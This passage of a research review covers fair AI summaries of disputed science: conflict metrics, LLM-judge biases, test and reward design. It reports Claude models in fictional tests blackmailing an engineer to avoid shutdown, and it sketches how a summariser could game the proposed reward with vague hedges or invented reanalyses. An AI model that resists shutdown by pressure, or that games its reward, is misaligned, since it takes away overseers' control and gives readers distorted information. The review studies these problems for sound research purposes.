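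The summary must also keep the review's level of certainty. Gumus found that 18% of answers from agents that had read the Cochrane review stated the effect more strongly than the review's certainty allowed. Many of these answers gave the right level of certainty but did not reflect it in the sentence about the effect. Some said flatly that a treatment made little or no difference when the certainty was low, though it is debatable whether that counts as an overstatement. But a summary that drops "probably" and keeps "Cochrane" attributes to the reviewers a claim they did not make.

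A study that appears after the review may not have been weighed by anyone. The summary can then give both:

> A new trial found that nelvorin prevents strokes; a 2026 review of nine earlier trials found no benefit.

This 18-word summary doesn't say which side is better supported, but it shows the reader that the new result goes against a larger body of work. That impression would be wrong if the new trial had more patients than the other nine combined, and the year should then be cut to make room for the word "larger".

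## How can one test whether a short summary is fair to a dispute?

A good test checks a summary against both the finding and the objections to it, then measures what people believe after reading it. Ordinary factuality scores cover neither the objections nor readers' beliefs. Newer measures can detect conflicting evidence and missing hedges, but researchers built them mostly for longer texts. Language models usually do the grading, and they tend to give lower scores to cautious wording.

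### Why a one-sided summary can get full marks

FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy from 2023, splits a text into short claims and reports the share that a reference collection supports. One supporting document is usually enough, so "Somnarel helps people fall asleep sooner" would pass because the original trial supports it, even if the collection also contains the reanalysis.

*MindCopilot* (2026) points out that scores based on similarity of meaning can also miss a lost hedge, because they barely change if a model deletes "some studies suggest".

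### ConflictScore, step by step

*ConflictScore*, which researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Microsoft released in June 2026, keeps the documents separate. A language model first splits an answer into individual claims. It then compares every claim with every document and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

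> CS-C = conflicted claims ÷ all claims
>
> CS-R = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

In the paper's main example, four of an answer's six claims are conflicted, so its CS-C is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38. FActScore would give the same answer a perfect 1.0, because every claim has at least one supporting document.

The two scores together show that, on the four conflicted claims, slightly more than half of the relevant documents contradicted the answer on average. The two unconflicted claims have no documents against them and add nothing to CS-R, so the ratios for the other four must add up to about 6 × 0.38, or 2.28, an average of 0.57.

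A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of the claim. For the claim that coffee can improve alertness but may also disrupt sleep, a study of either effect counts as support. Writers are therefore not penalised for reporting both sides in one sentence.

### How well does it detect conflicts?

The researchers tested the labelling on 2,293 claims from five existing datasets. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, 93.5% of the labels were correct. The labelling identified 90.1% of the conflicts and reported a conflict in only 2.3% of the claims that had none. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost as accurate.

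Disputed science is probably harder. About half of the conflicts came from documents that people or models had deliberately altered, for example by changing the University of Warsaw's founding year. The questions most like a scientific dispute were contentious ones with real web pages on each side. On those questions, Gemini reported a conflict in 16% of the 79 claims that had none, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29%.

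The researchers also checked 50 of the errors by hand. In 28 of them, the reference label was wrong or out of date, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher. Another 11 involved documents with statements on both sides of the question. One web page suggested that cats may read human emotions, then concluded that there is no evidence they can read our thoughts or emotions. Scientific papers often do something similar when they report a result and then list its limitations.

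The team then used the scores to test whether models write more balanced reports when asked to. Three models wrote three-paragraph reports on 100 topics with conflicting sources. GPT-5.4 mini had a CS-C, where lower is better, of 0.513 with no special instruction. Telling it to hedge and consider all perspectives lowered this to 0.504, and a detailed set of rules lowered it to 0.502. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano improved by less than 0.02, and Qwen3 32B got worse with the detailed rules (from 0.539 to 0.558).

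The measure may understate the improvement. The detailed rules required models to say who had reported what, which encourages sentences such as "A reports X; B reports Y". When the judge splits such a sentence, each half takes one side and can count as conflicted, even though the whole sentence is balanced.

### What happens with a one-sentence summary

Splitting matters even more in a short text. Take this 15-word summary of the somnarel dispute:

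> Somnarel may help people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner, though some researchers dispute the result.

Suppose the only documents are the trial and the reanalysis. If the judge treats the sentence as one claim, each document supports part of it, and both scores are a perfect 0. If the judge splits it at "though", one document supports the first claim and one opposes it, while only the reanalysis supports the second. CS-C is then 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, and CS-R is (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2, or 0.25.

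CS-C can only be 0 or 1 for a summary with one claim, and 0, 0.5 or 1 for a summary with two. CS-R is finer-grained. In another of the paper's examples, one document supports a single claim and five contradict it, so CS-C is 1 and CS-R is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. For notifications, CS-C is of little use unless it is averaged over many summaries.

A more serious problem is that the measure counts all documents equally. If a collection had ten papers showing that HIV causes AIDS and one by Peter Duesberg denying it, the statement "HIV causes AIDS" would be conflicted, with a CS-C of 1 and a CS-R of 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. "Scientists disagree about whether HIV causes AIDS" could score 0 on both, because each paper supports part of it. The measure would then reward false balance. The researchers acknowledge the equal weighting and suggest adjusting for each source's reliability, which would help here, but someone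 would have to judge that reliability first.

ConflictScore also doesn't penalise omissions. The summary "Researchers have tested somnarel in older adults" gets a perfect score but gives the reader almost no information. ConflictScore is therefore most useful for flagging one-sided claims, and evaluators need a different method to judge whether the summary handled them well.

### Checklists for certainty

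One can use a checklist to look for missing caveats directly. Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six concern certainty, including whether the summary overstates a conclusion by omitting hedges such as "may" or "suggests", and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact. A question in a different group is whether the summary omits a limitation that changes how one would interpret the information, which is very close to the deletion test for caveats.

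The judge answers each question on a scale from 1 to 10, and a program averages the answers within each of the five groups. A small model trained on human judgements then turns the five averages into a verdict. On news summaries in eight languages, this method had a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, where guessing would give 50%. The best rival method reached 72.0%, and asking the judge directly for a verdict gave 70.1%. The gain is modest, and the certainty questions were not reported separately.

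Four of those six questions test only for overstatement, so a summary that hedged everything would do well on them. The judge's instructions in *Jagged Judges* (2026) include a scale that could detect this, from 1 for no hedging to 5 for so much hedging that the position is hard to make out.

### Judges prefer longer summaries and certain positions

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarise 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four LLM judges compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. When a judge picked the same winner both times, the longer summary won 74% of the time, although the average difference was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the share fell to 57%.

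When the judges had to pick the better of two summaries, swapping the order also changed their choice for 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. They usually favoured the summary next to the article.

Letting judges call a draw did not reliably help on its own. When they also assessed each quality separately and wrote an analysis before deciding, order disagreement fell by 44% to 65%. But much of that drop came from draws, and judges using this procedure consistently picked a winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons.

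The judges were least consistent on informativeness, meaning which important facts a summary keeps. Even with both remedies, typical order disagreement was 42.7% for informativeness, compared with 4% for fluency. This is a problem for anyone testing whether a summary keeps important caveats. No human graded these summaries, so the study measured how consistent the judges were but not how often they were right.

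Stronger judges are also affected by order, but less so. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was reversed. A majority vote among several judges helped little because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Do judges mark down hedged text?

LLM judges often reject correct answers because they express uncertainty. An early test, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), gave judges a question, the right answer and a model's reply. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct replies, but only 73.7% when phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" were added. Human graders were about equally accurate on plain replies (87.3%) and hedged ones (87.0%). GPT-4 Turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more correct replies when they were hedged.

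The penalty varies widely between judges. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, took pairs of answers, made the worse one sound confident and added hedges to the better one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 5.9% of its correct verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 11.6%. Prometheus-7B, a small model, reversed 68.4%, even though its developers had trained it specifically to judge. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar bias in reward models, the automated raters that developers use in training. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty.

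Newer AI judges also favour confident wording in scientific writing. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 machine-learning papers in a confident and a cautious style, telling it to leave the science unchanged. Six models then reviewed both versions separately. All six scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, from 1.3 times as often for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 2.7 times for GPT-5.5 and 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. When the researchers changed the confident versions only by adding hedges, all three models they tested gave lower scores.

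The cautious papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and a human reviewer might also find that irritating. In all these experiments, the researchers added hedges that the evidence didn't call for. A judge that penalises a pointless "perhaps" might still approve of "may" when the source uses it. Nobody seems to have tested this on one-sentence summaries, so a team should check its own judge before relying on it. Asking the judge whether a summary mentions the reanalysis leaves less room for bias than asking which of two summaries is better.

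### A proposed test for very short summaries

The proposed design below combines these methods. No one has run it, and the numbers of packs and the weights are starting points.

The team first assembles 60 source packs, each with two to eight documents. Twelve packs cover each of the four situations that people call "disputed": dissent from broad agreement, a live split, a challenged new claim and an apparent conflict. The last 12 contain settled findings that nobody disputes. Some of the biomedical packs could come from the questions that Zhang and colleagues sorted by type of conflict. Every model gets the same documents and cannot search the web, so differences in results can't come from different sources.

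A few of the packs should be matched pairs with invented findings. Both packs in a pair describe the same original study, but the objection identifies a real error in one and rests on a misreading in the other. A model that writes the same summary for both is not weighing the objection. The pairs can also show whether a model dismisses strong challenges, which the audits of news and health answers could not do.

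Three specialists then read each pack before seeing any summaries. They list the caveats that pass the deletion test, agree on a weight from 1 to 3 for each, and write down how far the evidence favours one side. They also write their own summaries of at most 100, 40 and 15 words. These show how much a careful writer can keep at each length, so that a model doesn't lose marks for omissions that nobody could avoid.

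Each model writes summaries at the same three lengths, and a program counts the words. If a summary misses the limit, the team should record that separately and ask the model to try again. In the *Guardian* study, the share of first drafts within 10% of the requested length ranged from 60% for one model to 7% for another.

| Score | How to measure it | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat retention | Weight of the key caveats kept ÷ weight kept by the experts at the same length | 1 |
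| Certainty shift | Comparison with the experts' summary, from −2 (much less certain) to +2 (much more certain) | 0 |
| Proportion | Weight given to the objection compared with the experts' note, from −2 (far too little) to +2 (far too much) | 0 |
| Needless hedging | The 1-to-5 hedging scale, on settled findings only | 1 |

The certainty shift measure uses Belem and colleagues' method, but it compares the summary with the experts' wording instead of the original paper's, because the paper may already overstate its result. The test includes settled findings to catch a model that adds "may" or "some disagree" to everything. Such a model could do well on the disputed packs, but it would fail if it wrote that smoking may cause lung cancer.

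An LLM judge can do most of the scoring if the team gives it the pack, the experts' notes and one narrow question at a time. It should compare each pair of summaries in both orders and be allowed to call a draw. People should grade perhaps a tenth of the summaries as a check. The team should also test the judge on pairs of summaries that differ only in a hedge the source justifies, and replace any judge that picks the version without the hedge.

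The last part is a reader test, since a summary can contain every caveat and still leave people with the wrong idea. Each participant reads one summary and nothing else, then answers a few questions:

- How likely is it, from 0 to 100, that the claim is true?
- Whom does it apply to?
- Out of 100 specialists, how many would accept it?
- Would you do anything differently because of it?

The specialists who prepared the pack answer the same questions, so readers' answers can be compared with theirs. If readers' answers to the first question have a standard deviation of about 25 points, a team with 100 readers per summary has an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two summaries. Testing all 180 summaries from one model would take 18,000 readers, so most teams would have to test a sample, preferably one with many 15-word summaries.

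### Scoring one summary

The 15-word somnarel summary can show how the scoring works. All the ratings here are invented. Suppose that the experts' summary, also 15 words, is:

> In over-60s with mild insomnia, somnarel's 17-minute sleep benefit disappeared when a reanalysis counted dropouts.

| Key caveat | Weight | Kept by the model | Kept by the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only adults over 60 with mild insomnia took part | 3 | 0 | 3 |
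| A reanalysis including dropouts found no difference | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| The benefit was only 17 minutes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The trial had 84 participants | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3.5 | 8 |

The model gets half credit for the reanalysis because "some researchers dispute the result" shows that there is an objection but not that anyone checked the data. Its caveat retention is 3.5 ÷ 8, or 0.44. Dividing by all 10 points would give 0.35, penalising the model for two details that the experts couldn't fit in either.

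The model's version also sounds somewhat more certain than the experts', so its certainty shift is +1. In their note, the experts call the reanalysis probably the sounder of the two, but the model's version makes the dispute sound like a difference of opinion, so its proportion score is −1.

Suppose the specialists put the chance that somnarel helps older people with mild insomnia at 35 out of 100. A hundred readers of the model's summary put it at 58 on average, and another hundred who read the experts' summary put it at 41. The first group's average is 23 points too high. About 6 of those points seem to come from the 15-word limit, since the experts' readers were also 6 points too high, and the other 17 come from the model's choice of words.

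Combining these results into a single grade would hide which mistake a model tends to make. The weights are also debatable. If another panel gave the size of the effect 3 points and the population 2, this summary's retention would rise from 0.44 to 4.5 ÷ 8, or 0.56. The readers' answers don't depend on the weights, so if a summary has a high retention score but its readers are badly misled, the team should revise the scoring.

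## How can a model be prompted or trained to do this?

Telling a model to preserve a source's level of certainty makes it distort findings less often, but many distortions remain. Checking a draft against its sources and then revising it has helped on a test of factual questions. Training could probably do more, though the best-tested method teaches models to express their own uncertainty, which can differ from how uncertain a study's findings are.

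### What prompts can do

Belem and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, adding instructions to the prompt. They started with plain requests to paraphrase a scientific finding or rewrite it as news. They then added "Preserve semantics of the original text", next "Do not hallucinate", and finally "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three instructions, the share of paraphrases that changed a finding's certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, averaged over five models. For news rewrites it fell from 64.3% to 41.9%.

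The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty by similar proportions, so models still overstated certainty more often than they understated it. Only the third instruction, about certainty, balanced the two kinds of error. In paraphrases, it reduced the number of increases per decrease from 1.4 with the plain request to 1.0. That balance might help someone who reads thousands of summaries, but a patient who reads one still has a good chance of getting a distorted version. Because the researchers always added the instructions in the same order, the results don't show how well the third would work alone.

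A specific instruction at least seems safer than a general one, given that requests for accuracy backfired in the 2025 study of overgeneralisation. For a disputed finding, a prompt could name the caveats to keep:

> Summarise this finding in at most 20 words. Include whom or what the researchers studied. Match the source's level of certainty, and don't add hedges to well-established results. If other researchers have checked the claim, include what they found.

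This wording is a suggestion, and it can't work unless the objection is in the model's context. An assistant given only the somnarel abstract can't mention the reanalysis, so it should search for replies and replications before writing.

Prompts have had limited success elsewhere too. Detailed instructions to be balanced hardly improved the reports that the ConflictScore team evaluated. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested whether models hedge more when their confidence in an answer is lower. Prompting them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, but no wording worked best for every model. Even with the best prompt, models often failed to hedge low-confidence answers.

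Asking a model to choose a word from a standard scale is also risky. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to pick from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. The models usually gave the same answer when asked again, but their choices did not reliably follow the numbers. For example, a model might use a stronger term for a lower probability. Stating the key statistics in the prompt did not solve the problem. Most of the models were small, but the result is another reason for an assistant to copy the source's term instead of choosing its own.

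### Checking a draft and rewriting it

A model can also draft an answer, compare it with the sources and revise it. *ConflictScore* tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Each question had two possible answers, and the model received ten documents from a Google search. After it answered, the same model looked for claims that some documents supported and others contradicted, then answered again with that information. For comparison, the paper also tested a prompt that only encouraged the model to consider the evidence.

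The table gives percentages. The last two columns cover only the questions for which the check found a conflict.

| Model | Correct, documents only | Correct, evidence prompt | Correct, after feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9 | 86.8 | 89.0 | 74.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2 | 84.5 | 85.2 | 37.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 82.6 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 64.1 | 3.9 |
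| Qwen3 30B | 80.9 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 48.8 | 1.6 |

The correction rates are high, but they apply to only about 40 to 50 wrong answers per model. Across all questions, feedback did better than the evidence prompt by 0.8 to 2.2 percentage points.

The gains on TruthfulQA may not carry over to summaries. When there are only two options, a model that changes a wrong answer always chooses the right one, but a model that rewrites a bad summary can easily produce another bad one. TruthfulQA's questions also have accepted answers, whereas a scientific dispute may not have one yet.

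A summariser could also pass the check by being vague, because adding "but some scientists disagree" can remove a conflict from the score. After a few rounds of feedback, a model might present every lopsided dispute as evenly balanced.

One of the spoiled answers was to the question of whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal, but changed its answer after the check because several documents said that chewing was illegal too. A false scientific claim that is widely repeated could mislead a model in the same way. GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy rose by less than 0.2 points when a model first rated how trustworthy the documents were.

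Checking for particular faults may be better for short summaries. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model reject drafts that express more or less certainty than the source, though they did not test this. The second model could also check whether the draft names the population and mentions any reanalysis. The draft "Somnarel helps people sleep" would fail all three checks, which would show the writer what to fix.

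Claude Haiku 4.5 took about 10 seconds per claim to run such checks in the ConflictScore detection test. That delay is acceptable for a notification, which can arrive half a minute late, but not for a voice assistant in the middle of a conversation.

### How preference training discourages hedges

In preference training, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict their choices. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

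*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against hedges at each stage of this process in early chatbots. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without preference training used hedges such as "I think it's" more often than emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain it's", while versions with preference training did the reverse. When a reward model scored the openings of answers to questions about capital cities, plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

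The human preferences behind that reward model also leaned slightly against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Raters slightly preferred plain text to emphatic text too, so they seem to have disliked expressions of doubt without favouring emphatic confidence. One of the four datasets consisted of comparisons between summaries, which makes the result more relevant here, although the figures combine all four.

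A plain statement can sound just as certain as an emphatic one. In an experiment, 25 people relied on an AI's answer about 90% of the time when it was plain or emphatic, and about 10% of the time when it was hedged. A model that has learned to drop "may" can therefore mislead people even if it doesn't add "definitely".

More recent reward models still have this bias. *One Bias After Another* tested five, and all of them preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Several newer ones also penalised length, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an older preference for long answers. They sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. The wordy answers averaged 477 words, so this is weak evidence about 20-word summaries, but rewarding brevity could also train a model to cut caveats.

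The researchers partly fixed the bias against hedges without retraining the reward models. They recorded each model's internal activity as it read answers beginning "The answer is" and the same answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The average difference in activity showed how the model represented hedging, and they removed that component before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the reward models tended to prefer plain answers to questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers to questions they got wrong. Their performance on a standard benchmark barely fell.

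This would partly fix a summariser's reward model. When a source uses "may", the summary should usually keep it, even if the reward model gives the claim a very high probability of being true. The reward therefore has to be based on a comparison of the summary with its source.

### Teaching a model to express its own doubts

Models can learn to hedge in proportion to their uncertainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, describe a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

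1. The model answers the same question 10 times.
2. A second model estimates the confidence of each answer, which is the share of the other answers that don't contradict it.
3. A table converts that share into a phrase. For example, 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible", 0.55 to 0.7 "likely", and anything above 0.9 "certain".
4. Another model works the phrase into the answer, and the original model trains on the result.

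Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the aim is to make the model's wording match its confidence, whether or not it is right. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to confidence. OLMo 2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 with an ordinary prompt, 0.58 when asked to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after training. The trained model did almost as well on two other sets of questions. The share of questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on the main set.

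For summaries of research, however, the method measures the wrong uncertainty. Suppose a model reads only the somnarel abstract and says in all 10 of its answers that the drug speeds up sleep. No answer contradicts another, so the confidence is 1, which corresponds to "certain" in the table. The model may be certain of what the abstract claims, but a reader would think the word was about the drug.

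A developer could adapt the method by replacing the model's confidence with the certainty of the evidence, taken from a systematic review or from specialists who have read the sources. The model would then learn to write "probably" when the review reports moderate certainty. This would require outside judgements, which the original method avoids. Eikema and colleagues tested the original method only on question answering and left summaries that contain several claims for future work.

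### A reward for short summaries

Developers probably need to build the penalty for wrong answers into training, because explaining it in a prompt may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models on questions about mathematics, medicine and science. The prompt gave the penalty for a wrong answer, let the model decline to answer, and asked it to maximise its score. The models hardly ever declined, even when the penalty was high, and their expected scores soon fell below what they would have earned by declining every question.

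For short summaries, a training reward could combine the measures from the proposed test with a length limit. The weights here are only illustrative:

> reward = R − 0.25 × |S| − 0.25 × |P| − 0.1 × W

R is caveat retention, S is the certainty shift and P is proportion, each judged against the experts' summary or notes. The vertical bars mean that the penalty is the same for errors in either direction. W is the number of words over the limit. A summary gets no reward for being under the limit, because otherwise the model could raise its score by cutting caveats it had room for.

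The table scores three summaries of the somnarel dispute, each limited to 15 words. The caveats have the same weights as before, so R is the total weight of the caveats a summary keeps, divided by the 8 points the experts kept. The ratings for S and P are invented.

| Summary | Words | R | S | P | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Somnarel helps people fall asleep 17 minutes sooner, a new trial finds." | 12 | 0.25 | +2 | −2 | −0.75 |
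| "Somnarel hastened sleep in over-60s with mild insomnia; a reanalysis with dropouts found no difference." | 15 | 0.75 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| "Somnarel might possibly help some people sleep, but evidence is uncertain and experts may disagree." | 15 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |

The second summary rightly scores higher. It loses a quarter of a point because it presents the two analyses as equally sound, although the experts consider the reanalysis sounder. Adding "by 17 minutes" would raise R to 1 but take the summary three words over the limit, so the reward would drop to 0.45. With a penalty of 0.05 per extra word instead of 0.1, the longer version would score 0.60 and the model would learn to exceed the limit. A developer whose display cuts off long messages should therefore set a high penalty or reject summaries that are over the limit.

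The third summary shows how a model could exploit the reward. It would fit almost any drug, so a model could write it without understanding the trial. It gets half credit for hinting at an objection, and it is too vague to incur either penalty. Suppose a model tries to be specific instead, and writes something like the second summary 70% of the time and something like the first 30% of the time. Its average reward is 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.13. The vague template earns 0.19 every time, so training would favour it.

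Including settled findings in the training examples helps, but not enough. Plainly stating that smoking causes lung cancer would score 1, since there are no caveats to lose. Applying the vague template to it would score 0, because S would be −2 and P would be +2. If a fifth of the examples are settled, the specific model averages 0.30 and a model that hedges everything averages 0.15. But a model that states settled findings plainly and uses the template only for disputed ones averages 0.35.

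A better fix is to give credit for an objection only if the summary includes what somebody checked or found. The template then scores 0 on disputed findings, and the model that selectively uses it averages 0.20, below the specific model's 0.30. A model would probably learn other ways to get credit, such as mentioning a reanalysis that doesn't exist, so the reward should also heavily penalise unsupported claims.

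The reward also depends on who or what assigns the scores. If an LLM judge gave lower scores to hedged summaries or higher scores to longer ones, the model would learn to hedge less or write more. Developers would need far more expert notes than the 60 source packs in the proposed test could supply, and they should keep those packs out of training so that the test uses material the model hasn't seen.

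### Do principles work better than examples?

A developer could train a model on thousands of good summaries alone, or also teach it why each caveat belongs there. Anthropic has studied similar approaches for a different problem. In fictional tests, some Claude models acted unethically to reach a goal, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of training this behaviour out of older models.

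Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also tended to include the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A third dataset contained conversations in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. It worked as well as a dataset of test-like examples 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

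Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Their impression is that teaching principles can work better than training on examples alone, and that combining the two works best.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This view is less encouraging but compatible with the earlier account, since one method can generalise better than the others and still leave large gaps.

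Neither publication tested summaries, and the results may apply to them only in part. A model that blackmails someone can presumably recognise that blackmail is wrong, so training mainly has to get it to act on what it knows, but a model that overstates the somnarel trial may not know that leaving out dropouts can bias a result. Explaining why caveats matter could help a model keep the ones it recognises, but choosing between conflicting studies also takes skill, and models have done poorly at that even with clear instructions.

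To test whether explaining the choices behind summaries helps a model in new fields, a developer could train two copies of it on the same medical summaries. The developer would give one copy only the sources and finished summaries, and give the other copy a sentence explaining each choice as well, such as "The reanalysis stays because it could change whether a reader takes the drug." Both copies would then summarise disputes in physics and economics, at lengths not used in training. If the second copy kept more of the important caveats without hedging settled findings, that would be good evidence for teaching the reasons.
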